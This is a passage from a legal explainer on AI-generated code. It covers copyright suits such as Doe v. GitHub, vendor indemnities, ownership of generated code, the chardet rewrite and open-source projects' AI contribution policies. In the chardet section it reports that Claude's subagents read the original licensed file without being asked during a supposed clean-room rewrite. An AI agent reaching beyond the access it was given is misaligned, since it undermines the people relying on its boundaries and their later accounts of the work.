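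The court upheld the dismissal because the programmers had alleged no removal of information from an existing copy. It did not base its decision on Judge Tigar's test. The claim failed even though the complaint alleged that Copilot sometimes produced identical code, so an identical copy is not enough by itself. A difference between the copies does not automatically defeat a claim either. According to CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), the court recognised that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed the information.

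The programmers still have two contract claims before Judge Tigar. They accuse the companies of breaking open-source licences, and GitHub of breaking its own terms by selling users' code. The licence claim may matter more to Copilot's users than the appeal did. If Copilot breaches a licence by reproducing a function without its notice, the function's author could argue that a company which ships the function has breached it too.

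### How the two sides read the ruling

In *Appellants' Reply Brief*, the programmers' lawyers, Saveri, Young, Butterick and colleagues (2025), argued that section 1202(b) does not require copies to be identical. Authors' and publishers' associations supported them, fearing that if the law covers only perfect copies, anyone can escape it by changing a variable name. The defendants replied that the dispute over identical copies was a distraction because the law requires actual removal, and they won on that point.

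The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had filed a brief with Public Knowledge supporting the defendants. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, calls the outcome a big win for internet users and programmers, and criticises the lawsuit as an attempt to stretch a narrow rule into a new source of liability. CCIA, a technology trade association that had also backed the defendants, announced that the court "saves AI Training". That headline overstates the ruling, because the court left the input theory undecided and did not rule on whether training is fair use.

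The court also did not hold that generated code is free of infringement. The programmers had not brought an infringement claim, and even CCIA accepts that such code can lead to liability under copyright law or the DMCA. If the payroll company ships 40 distinctive lines from somebody else's program, it cannot use *Doe v. GitHub* as a defence to an ordinary infringement claim.

Some uses of AI tools could still violate section 1202(b). For example, a developer might tell an agent to copy a file from a library but leave out the header with the author's name. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about newly generated text would hardly protect the developer, because the existing file contained that information and the developer chose to remove it. The copyright owner would also have to show the required knowledge. The case is harder if the agent drops the header unprompted, because the law requires intent.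 Developers can avoid the problem by telling agents to keep all notices when they reuse a file.

Other courts may decide these questions differently. In a Stanford Law Review note published before the Ninth Circuit's ruling, Bersh (2026) described a growing split among district courts and proposed limiting section 1202 claims to outputs that exactly match the training data. That rule would have been more favorable to the programmers than the Ninth Circuit's, since an exact match might have been enough. According to Sookman (2025), a judge in New York ruled in December 2025 that claims over infringing outputs and removed copyright information could both proceed in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI.

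The input theory has since gained ground in New York, too. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI in February 2024 for removing authors' names and other details from their articles before training ChatGPT on them. A district judge dismissed the case for lack of standing. McDermott (2026) reports in *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* that the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, set that decision aside on 4 December 2026 and sent the case back. The vote was 2–1, and the judges decided only that the publishers may sue, as Faisal (2026) explains in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*. If the publishers win, OpenAI would be liable for how it prepared the data, but a developer who used the finished model had no part in that.

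### What the training rulings mean for users

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup approved the training but not Anthropic's library of pirated books. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work, and Alsup said they would have a different case if it had. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had too little evidence of harm to their market, but he warned that such training would often be illegal. In tests, Meta's model reproduced no more than 50 words of any of the authors' books. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors have asked for permission to appeal, citing divergent decisions.

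Neither decision helps a user whose output contains a copy, because both judges approved training in cases where no substantial copying in the output was at issue. For the same reason, the decisions don't support a vendor that cites them to reassure customers about output.

In September 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, ruled that the start-up ROSS Intelligence had no fair-use defence for training a legal search tool on summaries from its rival Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges emphasised that the case was not about generative AI, but that copyright lawyers expect others to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. For most users, the practical risk is that a vendor with a similar legal problem has to withdraw or retrain a model they depend on. The risk is more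 direct for a company that trains its own model on a competitor's material, as ROSS did.

The most relevant ruling so far on copied output came in November 2025, when the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that a model that has memorised a text contains a copy of it, and that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for the output. OpenAI could appeal.

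The second part of that judgment is little reassurance to developers, because GEMA's prompts simply asked for the lyrics and the case did not involve anyone selling the output. The first part may be a problem for users of open-weight models. If parameters that contain memorised text are a copy of it, a German company that downloads them may be making an unauthorised copy on its own server. No court appears to have held a user liable on this ground.

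### What the vendors promise to pay

An indemnity is a vendor's promise to defend a customer against certain claims and pay the resulting costs. The five largest providers all offer one to business customers. The table describes their standard terms as published in 2025, so a company should check the current versions and its own contract.

| Vendor | Plans covered | Claims covered | Main conditions for code | Cap |
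|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, for GitHub Copilot | Business and Enterprise | Intellectual-property claims over Copilot's suggestions | Duplicate-detection filter set to block; suggestion unmodified | None |
| OpenAI | API and ChatGPT Enterprise | Intellectual-property claims over output, except for trademarks used in trade | Customer used the available filters and citations; output not modified or combined with other products | None |
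| Anthropic | API and business plans | Claims over paid use, training data and output; not patents that the output uses or trademarks used in trade | Output not modified or combined with other technology | None |
| Google | Paid cloud services, including Gemini Code Assist Standard and Enterprise | Claims over training data and over unmodified output | Filters and source citations not disabled or ignored; customer stops using the output when the owner objects | None |
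| Amazon | Q Developer Pro and Amazon's own models | Claims over output | Tool's features and instructions not bypassed; no infringement caused by customising the model; customer stops after notice | None |

"None" means the vendor's general limit on liability, often a year's fees, doesn't apply to the indemnity. All five also exclude customers who knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe, and most exclude claims caused by the content of the customer's prompt. If a developer pastes half of a GPL function and asks for the rest, the company will probably have to pay for its own defence.

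Individual plans such as Copilot Pro, ChatGPT Plus and Claude Max have no such protection. A freelancer who pays for one of them carries the whole risk, and so does an employer whose developer uses a personal account on company code. Vendors also often exclude preview features from the protection until their general release.

### Conditions that ordinary programming can break

Programmers almost never ship a model's output unchanged. They rename variables, fix errors and connect it to the rest of the program. If the payroll company's developer changes `hours_worked` to `hrs` in a copied function, the vendor may argue that the company modified the output. If the function calls a third-party database library, a vendor whose terms exclude combinations with other software may argue that the exclusion applies.

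A sensible reading would exclude only claims caused by the change or combination. If the owner complains about 40 lines that the model copied verbatim, renaming a variable elsewhere did not cause the infringement. Some terms support this reading better than others, and no court appears to have tested any of them. A company with enough bargaining power should ask for wording that still covers the unmodified part of the output after a developer edits the rest.

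The company also has to show that the code came from the tool. Under US law, copyright owners have three years to sue, and many courts start counting only when the owner discovers the copying or should have discovered it. The payroll company keeps its basic record of AI use for one year, which may be too short. It could keep that record, along with the tool's plan and filter settings at the time, for as long as it sells the product, and delete full prompts much earlier. Noting the tool and model in each Git commit would preserve part of this record with little effort.

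Even a valid indemnity doesn't cover everything. Normally the customer has to report the claim promptly, and the vendor takes over the defence and decides whether to settle. The vendor pays the lawyers and any judgment or settlement, but usually not the cost of rewriting the code, sales lost during an injunction or revenue lost when a customer cancels. An indemnity that covers only infringement may also exclude claims for breach of an open-source licence. An indemnity is therefore a good reason to choose a business plan, but it doesn't remove the need to check for copied code.

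### No known claims, and open-weight models

There is no publicly known case of a copyright owner suing a company merely for using or shipping code that an AI coding tool produced, or of a customer claiming under one of these five indemnities for such code. Companies tend to settle such disputes privately, so there may have been a few that never became public.

The lack of lawsuits is reassuring, but it could have causes other than a low rate of copying. Copyright owners can't search closed source code, and they can examine little of a program that runs only on its maker's servers, such as a payroll service. Many owners didn't register their copyright early and would recover less than their lawyers cost. An AI tool's vendor is also a more attractive defendant than most of its customers, because it has far more money and appears to be responsible for many copies at once. Anyone can search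 the code of open-source projects, but those projects usually have less money to pay damages.

A company that downloads an open-weight model generally gets no indemnity. The licence typically disclaims all warranties, so the company must pay for its own legal defence even if the model reproduced the code by itself. The model also has no filter to detect copied code unless the coding tool adds one. Some vendors do offer indemnity for models that anyone can download. IBM, for example, covers customers who use its open Granite models through its paid platform, but not people who download the same models for free.

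For the payroll company, this weakens the case for running its own model, unless confidentiality requires it. If the two or three developers who work on restricted client code use a local model, it is more important to run the snippet scanner on that model's code than on the hosted tool's, because the company will have to pay for any mistake. The company should also check its client contracts, since many require the contractor to promise that the delivered code infringes nobody's rights. A contractor who uses an open-weight model makes that promise without a similar promise from anyone else.

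## Establishing who owns generated code

US copyright law protects only what a human has created. A company may therefore have no copyright in code it generates with a model, even if that code copies nobody else's, and the code may have no other owner.

### The human-authorship rule

The leading case involves a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register with the U.S. Copyright Office in 2019. According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain*, he said a machine had created it autonomously and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Office refused to register it, and Thaler sued.

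Thaler lost in the district court in 2023 and in the federal appeals court in Washington in March 2025. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the appeals court held that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". It based this on the statute, under which copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and some rights pass to the author's widow or widower. These provisions make no sense for a machine.

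On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court can still take up the question later.

*Thaler* was an easy case because Thaler claimed no human contribution. Developers usually plan, correct and test what a tool produces, and the decision doesn't settle how much of this work is enough for copyright. The best guide is the U.S. Copyright Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025), which the Office's examiners have to follow but courts don't.

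Using AI to assist a human author doesn't affect copyright, according to the Office. Where the tool produces the material itself, a person can still own:

- **Their own work, where it is still recognisable in the output.** A developer who pastes in her own function and asks the tool to tidy it keeps her copyright in whatever survives.
- **A creative selection or arrangement.** In 2023 the Office registered a comic book containing images from Midjourney, an image generator. The registration covered the human author's text and her arrangement of words and pictures, but not the images.
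- **Creative changes.** As Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, quotes the Office, the modifications must themselves "meet the standard for copyright protection". Renaming a variable hardly would.

Prompts alone are not enough to establish copyright in the output, at least with the tools generally available in early 2025. When the US Copyright Office prompted a system for a picture of a cat, the system determined the cat's breed and pose and added an unrequested human hand, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*. Revising the prompt many times doesn't help, because US copyright law doesn't protect effort alone.

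Copyright protects only choices such as structure and wording, and the model usually makes these even when a programmer's specification determines exactly what a function does. A developer who dictated a function almost line by line would have a better claim to the code, though few people use the tools that way.

An older case about payroll software, *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), supports this. The Ninth Circuit held that a woman who had told programmers what her company needed, but took no part in the coding, was not an author of the program. The U.S. Copyright Office's court brief, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), cites this decision and a contrasting case, in which a man who assembled several maps and directed a printer in detail could be the author of the result because the printer only carried out his instructions. A model given a two-sentence request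 is much more like the programmers in *Payday* than the printer.

### The pending test of prompts

The brief was filed in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, which may produce the first court ruling on detailed prompting. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make a picture that won a state fair award. He entered prompts at least 624 times, chose an image, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it.

The Office accepted that the retouching added something creative and offered to register that part. Allen refused to exclude the underlying image, so the Office rejected the whole application. He asked a federal court in Colorado to overturn the refusal and moved for judgment in August 2025. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, he compares his use of AI to the use of a camera. The Office filed its own motion for judgment on 16 January 2026, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled since.

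A win for Allen would help companies that want to claim ownership of generated code, but other courts could disagree with a single district judge. Meanwhile, the Office registers works made partly with AI. It counted hundreds of such registrations in January 2025 and thousands a year later.

### Britain and China

British copyright law covers computer-generated works that have no human author. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines the author of such a work as the person "by whom the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work are undertaken". Protection lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made.

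The payroll company might therefore own code in Britain that nobody owns in the United States. But it might have to argue over whether its developer or the AI vendor made the arrangements. In *Nova v. Mazooma*, a 2006 dispute over an arcade game, an English judge treated the game's programmer, not the player, as the author of the images on the screen. It is also unclear how a work without a human author can meet the modern test of originality, which looks for an author's own creative choices. In December 2024 the British government consulted on abolishing the rule, so a company would be unwise to base its business on it.

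Chinese courts have sometimes been more willing to recognize copyright for the person who writes the prompt, though this does not help a company in an American court. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court upheld a man's copyright in an AI-generated portrait because he had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings.

### A program that people partly wrote

Suppose the payroll company's new overtime system has 10,000 lines of code. Employees wrote 20% of them, edited 30% after a tool generated them, and accepted the other 50% from the tool unchanged.

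| Lines | Origin | Probably protected under US law |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Written by employees | Yes, apart from standard code and anything the task dictates |
| 3,000 | Generated, then edited | Only the creative edits |
| 5,000 | Accepted unchanged | No, though people's selection and arrangement of the parts may be |

If employees rewrote 800 of the edited lines and only renamed things or fixed small errors in the other 2,200, the company has a good claim to about 2,800 lines, or 28% of the program. Adding the first two rows would overstate its claim at half.

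The arrangement of generated code could add some copyright protection if an employee decided how to divide the system into modules and how they fit together, but not if an agent made those decisions. This protection is narrow. A rival who copies the entire system will probably infringe, because the copy includes the parts humans contributed, but one who copies a single generated module of 400 lines probably won't.

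AI vendors' terms commonly give the customer whatever rights the vendor has in the output, which prevents ownership disputes between them. But if copyright doesn't protect the output, the vendor has no copyright to transfer.

To register the overtime system, the company has to disclose the 5,000 lines of generated code, because that is far more than the trivial amount the Copyright Office ignores. The disclosure can be short and doesn't have to mark every line. The company could claim "code written by employees, and their selection, arrangement and modification of generated code", and exclude "code generated by artificial intelligence".

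Failing to disclose generated code when registering a copyright is risky. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a 2023 case in which a court invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude somebody else's material. An honest registration is useful because courts presume that the facts in it are correct.

If a company sues over a copied module, it will have to show which lines people wrote. Notes in the Git history about AI use will help, but the defendant can use the same notes to find the parts that copyright doesn't protect.

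### Living without copyright

For the 5,000 unchanged lines, the company has to rely mainly on secrecy and contracts. Unlike copyright, a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and secrecy ends once the company publishes the code. A company that runs a payroll service on its own servers loses little without copyright, because rivals never see the source code. A company that sells source code, or a library that customers can read, has much more to lose.

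Copyleft projects are in a worse position, because they publish their code and depend on copyright to keep it open. Anyone can copy uncopyrighted code without a license, so the GPL's conditions don't bind them. A company could take a purely generated function from a GPL project and use it in a closed product without publishing any source code.

A company that wants to reuse a function from a copyleft project without following the license, on the grounds that AI generated it, would first have to know that no human had contributed to it, and few projects record that. This uncertainty probably protects copyleft projects for now, because a company that guesses wrong has infringed somebody's copyright.

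Ownership also matters when a company is sold. A buyer normally wants the seller to promise that it owns its software, and a seller whose program is half generated can't promise this without exceptions. The payroll company can expect the buyer to ask which tools its developers used, under which plans, and which products contain the output. If it can't answer, the buyer may lower the price or hold back part of it. The missing copyright alone is unlikely to ruin the sale of a business whose value lies in its customers and its knowledge of union agreements.

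### The chardet rewrite

An AI agent rewrote the Python library chardet in early 2026. The dispute that followed raised the questions of whether the original author still had rights in the new code and whether anyone else did.

Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 as a Python version of code from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. He released it under the LGPL, a milder copyleft licence that lets closed programs use a library as long as changes to the library stay open. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. Discussing the rewrite in *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard explains that the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library in 2015, and that he had wanted to solve this ever since. The old design had also become slow.

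Version 7.0.0 came out on 2 March 2026 as a "ground-up, MIT-licensed rewrite" with the same name and interface, according to chardet's *Changelog* (2026). Two days later Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. On 24 March the project switched from MIT to 0BSD, which, unlike MIT, doesn't require users to keep a notice. The change also applies to all earlier 7.x versions, according to the changelog, and the project's current documentation still lists 0BSD.

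### How the rewrite differed from a clean room

In a traditional clean-room rewrite, the programmers work only from another team's description of the original program. Compaq used this method in 1982 to make a compatible version of the IBM PC's BIOS. The separation helps show that the programmers didn't copy the original code, because they never saw it.

Blanchard tried to approximate this. He wrote the requirements, and Claude wrote the code in an empty repository, with instructions not to use GPL or LGPL code. The work took five days. But Blanchard had worked on the old code for more than a decade, and Claude had trained on it. When he asked Claude to describe chardet from memory, it gave a detailed account of the design, with some mistakes.

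Claude also read some of the old code. Blanchard had it read three files that he says are essentially his own, to reuse facts such as which encodings belong to which language. On 27 February, Claude's subagents (helper agents it starts itself) read all 567 lines of a central file without being asked. Blanchard had finished the detection engine two days earlier and was now working on compatibility with the old interface.

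In his first reply to Pilgrim, he said he had worked "with no access to the old source tree" (quoted in Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*). The transcripts he later published show that this claim was too strong. He deserves credit for publishing them, since nobody could have corrected the claim without them.

### Independent work or derivative

Pilgrim argues that the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the licensed code, and that using a code generator gives them no extra rights. The blog post *You never actually own a project, you merely look after it* agrees with him. Corbet adds that a low similarity score doesn't settle whether the new code is a derivative. If a model translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, the score would be low, but most people would still call the result a derivative.

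Blanchard relies on the finished code. The plagiarism detector JPlag found three matches between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, totalling 47 tokens, all import statements and similar routine code. A second detector, Copydetect, found some more substantial overlap, including a table of equivalent encodings. Blanchard attributes this overlap to facts and to the problem itself. Git's line-by-line authorship record lists no part of version 7 under Pilgrim's name.

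Some of these measurements are better evidence than others. The Git record is weak because Git credits whoever last changed a line, so a disguised copy would also appear under Blanchard's name. The same weakness affects his statement that 510 of the 567 lines in the central file are his. Average similarity can also mislead. Between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 it fell to 3.3% because Blanchard had added a lot of other code, even though the detection code was carried over unchanged. Moumoula and colleagues also showed that agents with access to the original can produce code with very low JPlag scores.

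The design is better evidence. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping its own running score. The new one passes the text through 12 steps that either give an answer or rule out candidates. Blanchard compared it with encoding detectors from Firefox, Google and IBM, and found that they use much the same techniques as version 7. That makes it more plausible that the shared ideas come from the task of detecting encodings.

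Two experienced open-source lawyers tend to agree with him. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the LGPL because nobody had identified protected material that survived from the old versions. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks this is probably right. She thinks the possible misstep was reusing the name, though that is a question of trademarks and community expectations more than copyright.

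Under US law, Blanchard seems to have the stronger case. Pilgrim's point about exposure helps prove access, but he would also need to show that version 7 contains protected expression from the old code that is his own and not Mozilla's. The rewrite can be lawful without a clean room, but the lack of one means that Blanchard can't deny access and has to win on the differences between the programs. No court has yet decided such a case about an AI rewrite.

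### Who owns version 7

Blanchard's best argument against Pilgrim weakens his own claim to copyright. He says he had Claude write the code partly so that its details wouldn't come from his memory of the old version. But if Claude chose the details, the Copyright Office would probably not regard Blanchard as their author. He designed, reviewed and revised the program, so he may own his edits and some of its arrangement. chardet's changelog marks the entries that contributors developed with Claude, and most entries since August are marked.

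The blog post *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) describes a problem with the MIT licence whether or not version 7 derives from the old code. If it does, releasing it under MIT violates the LGPL. If it is a new work by a machine, it may be in the public domain, which would leave no copyright to license. Blanchard acknowledges that 0BSD avoids the second problem, because a licence with no conditions gives users nothing to breach. It doesn't solve the first, because he can't license Pilgrim's code under 0BSD either.

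A project that moved in the other direction, using an agent to rewrite an MIT library and releasing the result under the GPL, would have more trouble because it might be unable to enforce the new licence. As a reader called vadim observed in a comment on Corbet's article, MIT is already close to having no copyright, while licences like the GPL depend on it.

### What it means for copyleft and for chardet's users

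If courts accept rewrites like this one, a developer could replace a copyleft library in days instead of the months a clean-room team once needed. Blanchard concedes that this is a legitimate concern, but points out that free software itself began by reimplementing Unix. Meeker expects maintenance to limit the effect, because whoever rewrites a library must then maintain it, which nearly always costs more than complying with the licence. This argument is convincing for a large, changing project, but less so for a small library that rarely needs attention.

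Some distributors have been cautious. In April a developer of Yocto, a project for building custom Linux systems, responded to an upgrade proposed in Wang's *python3-chardet* (2026) by noting that neither Fedora nor Debian had adopted version 7. In July Yocto rejected a similar proposal, Anavi's *python3-chardet* (2026), though not necessarily because of the licence.

The payroll company can avoid taking sides. If it uses chardet as an unmodified library, it can follow the LGPL's conditions for version 7 as well by keeping the notices, offering the library's source code and letting customers replace the library with another version. This takes little effort, and the company would be safe whichever of the two men is right.

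## Setting rules for AI-generated contributions to open-source projects

An open-source project publishes code from strangers, usually without a legal department or a vendor's indemnity. If somebody submits a copied function, anyone can find it in the public source, and everyone who downloads the project receives it. Maintainers can't control which tools contributors use, only what code they accept and what they require contributors to promise.

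### What a contributor certifies

Many projects require a Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence. The Linux kernel project introduced it in 2004, while the company SCO was claiming that Linux contained code copied from Unix. Contributors accept it by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name and email address to each commit.

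Suppose a developer at the payroll company fixes a bug in an open-source calendar library that the overtime system uses. The full certificate appears in QEMU's *Code provenance*, a policy page of a project whose software imitates one kind of computer on another. It has four clauses:

- Under (a), the contributor created the code, at least in part, and has the right to submit it. The developer can rely on this if she wrote the fix herself and her employer, which owns it, agrees.
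- Under (b), the code is based on earlier work that, "to the best of my knowledge", has an open-source licence allowing this use. This would cover a function she adapted from an MIT-licensed project.
- Under (c), another person who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave her the code, and she has not changed it.
- Under (d), she understands that her contribution and sign-off are public and that the project keeps a record of them indefinitely.

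Every contributor accepts clause (d) and relies on at least one of the others. If the certificate turns out to be false, it still gives the project a named person to contact and some evidence that the project took care, but it doesn't cover the project's legal costs.

### Whether anyone can certify generated code

Now suppose Claude wrote the fix. In *docs*, the June 2025 patch (proposed change) that set out QEMU's ban on generated code, Berrangé argued that a contributor can't credibly certify such code under (b) or (c). Clause (b) covers the licence of earlier work, and the developer doesn't know which earlier work, if any, the model drew on. Clause (c) requires another person to have certified the code, and a model isn't a person. QEMU's policy adds that even if a vendor trained its model only on open-source code, some of the licences would probably be incompatible with QEMU's own.

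The argument leaves out clause (a), which most users of AI tools would probably choose. The developer described the bug and corrected the output, so she can say that she created the patch "in part". But she must still have the right to submit it, and clause (a) makes no exception for what she didn't know. If the model reproduced somebody's GPL function and the library has an MIT licence, her statement is false even if she believed it.

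Projects that accept generated code can argue that projects have never fully known where their code comes from. A programmer may unknowingly reproduce a function she read years ago at another company, and no project asks her to prove that she hasn't. On this view, the project needs a person who has read the code, has good reason to think it is acceptable and will answer for it. The Linux kernel's rules, reproduced in *Guidance for AI tools and developers using AI assistance*, follow this approach by requiring the human submitter to ensure that the code complies with the licence, sign it off and take full responsibility for it.

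The reply is convincing about responsibility but less so about whether the developer can know where the code came from. She can find out whether a patch works by reading it, but not whether the same lines exist in a GPL project she has never seen, and scanners miss short or altered copies. Copying is very unlikely in a ten-line fix built from the calendar library's own functions, so she can sign that in good conscience, but she has much less reason for confidence in a 600-line general-purpose parser.

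Doubts about who owns generated code don't by themselves rule out accepting it, because if nobody owns a fix, no permission is needed. Bonzini (2026) makes the same distinction in *docs/devel*, saying that the certificate concerns the right to contribute code, not whether the contributor was creative.

### QEMU's ban and the proposal to relax it

Under QEMU's 2025 policy, maintainers decline any contribution that they know or suspect contains AI output. Contributors may use AI for research, static analysis or debugging, as long as none of its output ends up in the patch. Berrangé noted that vendors who see no licensing problem have a conflict of interest. He expected the legal questions to be resolved eventually and thought it best to "start strict and safe, then relax".

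Michael Tsirkin, another QEMU developer, objected that the ban covered work with nothing creative in it. If a developer changes a function's parameters, a model can update every call to it, and only the original change is expressive. Kevin Wolf replied that conventional tools could already do this reliably. Stefan Hajnoczi pointed out that describing such a change in English is easier than writing the search patterns those tools need, and suggested avoiding AI for anything a developer thinks is copyrightable.

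QEMU invited contributors to propose exceptions. In *docs/code-provenance*, Bonzini acknowledged that exceptions don't solve the copyright problem, but said they state a position that a reasonable contributor could hold and that the project is comfortable with. The patch *docs/code-provenance* then proposed to exempt non-creative changes. On 25 May 2026, Tsirkin (2026) tried again in *code-provenance* with a patch that he considered too timid. Peter Maydell, another maintainer, wanted the discussion to take place before new text was written.

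Four days later, Bonzini posted the second version of a broader proposal. He argued that the risk now looked smaller, because projects that accepted AI help had not run into serious legal trouble and companies such as Red Hat had judged the risk acceptable. He conceded that a community of individual developers lacks the legal support a company has, and that even an unfounded dispute would distract it for a long time.

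Bonzini didn't think that careful reviewers could reliably catch copied code, so he proposed to limit the damage instead. Contributors could use AI where a copyright problem would be "easy to revert and unlikely to spread":

- mechanical changes, preferably made with a conventional tool
- bug fixes of up to 20 lines, not counting tests
- documentation and comments
- tests, if the contributor confirms that each one checks what it should.

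Anything else would need a maintainer's agreement beforehand. Contributors would add an "AI-used-for:" line to the commit, naming code, tests, documentation or research.

This is a sensible way to deal with a risk that nobody can measure well, because it is based on how hard a mistake would be to fix. If a test turns out to be copied, a maintainer can delete it in an afternoon, but removing a memory-handling function after three years, when fifty other functions call it, could take weeks.

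Maydell pointed out that letting each maintainer waive the limits is reasonable if they exist to save maintainers work, but not if they exist to stop copied code from spreading through the project, since one maintainer would then be deciding for everybody. Tsirkin answered that a maintainer might judge some code so specific to QEMU that accidental copying is practically impossible. Bonzini gave the example of code that has to follow a Linux kernel interface that kernel developers are still changing. Both replies support a narrow exception for QEMU-specific code better than they support letting maintainers waive the limits whenever they choose.

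Maydell also disliked the idea of generated documentation. He argued that code at least has to compile and pass tests, while only people can check documentation, and that a comment should record what the programmer intended. Tsirkin thought AI would greatly help people who write English as a second language.

It is unclear whether QEMU has adopted the proposal. Vanek, in *SQLite won't accept AI-written code*, wrote that QEMU had "decided to let some back in", but on 25 August 2026 the project's policy page still stated the full ban, with no exceptions. In September, Bennée (2026) published *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* on QEMU's blog. He advised people who find bugs automatically to propose a patch as well, and warned that a patch which rearranges half the program may rest on a model's misunderstanding. That advice fits poorly with a total ban, so the project may have relaxed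 its rule by then, at least in practice. Contributors should check the current policy page before sending anything.

### Rules in other projects

| Project | Generated code | Conditions or exceptions | Rule as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo, a Linux distribution | Banned | – | April 2024 |
| NetBSD, an operating system | Presumed tainted | Core team may approve it in writing beforehand | 2024 |
| SQLite, a database | Refused | Bug reports welcome if they include a reproducible test case | 2026 |
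| OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java | Refused | Private use to understand, debug and review code | 2026 |
| Fedora, a Linux distribution | Accepted | Contributor is responsible and discloses significant use | October 2025 |
| Linux kernel | Accepted | Human sign-off, tag for AI help | 2026 |
| Debian, a Linux distribution | No project-wide rule | – | March 2026 |

In the motion that Vanek quotes, Gentoo's council warned that generated code might infringe somebody's copyright, and that it might weaken Gentoo's own copyright and "void the guarantees given by copyleft licensing". The council also complained that models are good at producing plausible but meaningless content, which developers then have to check.

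Vanek attributes SQLite's refusal to its unusual legal position. SQLite is in the public domain, and its contributors sign papers to keep it there. This explanation is plausible, though only one of Gentoo's two reasons, the risk of copied code, can apply to SQLite. Code that nobody owns does no harm to a project that claims no copyright, but a copied function would be a serious problem because SQLite promises its users that the program has no owner. SQLite recently deleted "(currently)" from its statement that it doesn't accept agentic code, so it apparently intends the refusal to last.

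NetBSD puts the burden of proof on the contributor. It treats generated code like any other code of doubtful origin, which developers may not commit without written approval from the core team. This rule is less strict than Gentoo's ban, but a contributor would have trouble showing where a model's output came from.

The Linux kernel's rules for AI-generated contributions shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. An AI agent may not add a Signed-off-by line, because the purpose of the Developer Certificate of Origin is to make a human accountable for every patch. Fedora's rules are similar, but contributors don't have to disclose routine help with grammar or spelling.

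In early 2026, Debian's developers discussed a draft resolution on AI contributions but didn't vote on it, which left the decision to individual maintainers.

### How common bans are

Most projects with a policy accept generated code, although bans get a lot of attention. *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, lists 86 organisations, 72 of them with formal policies. Other researchers have counted policies in popular GitHub projects.

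| Survey | Where the policies came from | Policies | Allow generated code | Reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hora and Robbes, May 2026 | 1,000 popular repositories | 118 | 78% | 22% |
| Hora and colleagues, September 2026 | 2,000 popular repositories, plus 36 well-known projects and organisations | 281 | 83.3% | 14.9% |
| Robles and German, September 2026 | The 118 policies from May, plus a list kept by volunteers | 209 | – | 20% |
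| RedMonk, 2026 | Organisations that RedMonk found or readers suggested | 72 | Most | – |

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) compares its result with that of *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) and reports no move towards restriction. But the two figures are not really comparable, because the first study counted projects that discourage AI, such as the social network Mastodon, which "generally" doesn't encourage it, while the second counted only those that forbid it. The second sample also included 36 projects the researchers had chosen themselves.

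None of these percentages describes open source as a whole. The researchers found an AI policy in only 245 of the 2,000 repositories, about 12%, and a project without one has neither permitted nor banned generated code. The policies are also very new. Of the 92 files devoted entirely to AI rules, eight date from 2025 and 84 from 2026.

### Copyright compared with quality and workload

Maintainers who prohibit or restrict AI contributions mention copyright less often than bad code and lack of time. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) records the reasons given by 42 projects that prohibit AI and 34 that allow it under strict conditions. Robles and German used Claude Code for a first classification and then checked every case by hand.

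| Reason | 42 projects that prohibit AI | 34 projects that regulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' workload | 81% | 88% |
| Quality of the code | 79% | 100% |
| Copyright and licensing | 57% | 26% |
| Developer Certificate of Origin | 36% | – |
| Ethics, including labour and energy use | 19% | – |

Nearly all of these projects worry about quality and workload, whether or not they ban AI. They differ most on copyright, which projects that ban AI cite more than twice as often as those that don't. Legal doubt may therefore lead some projects to ban AI rather than allow it with conditions, but the figures can't prove this, because a project that has already decided on a ban can easily add copyright to its reasons.

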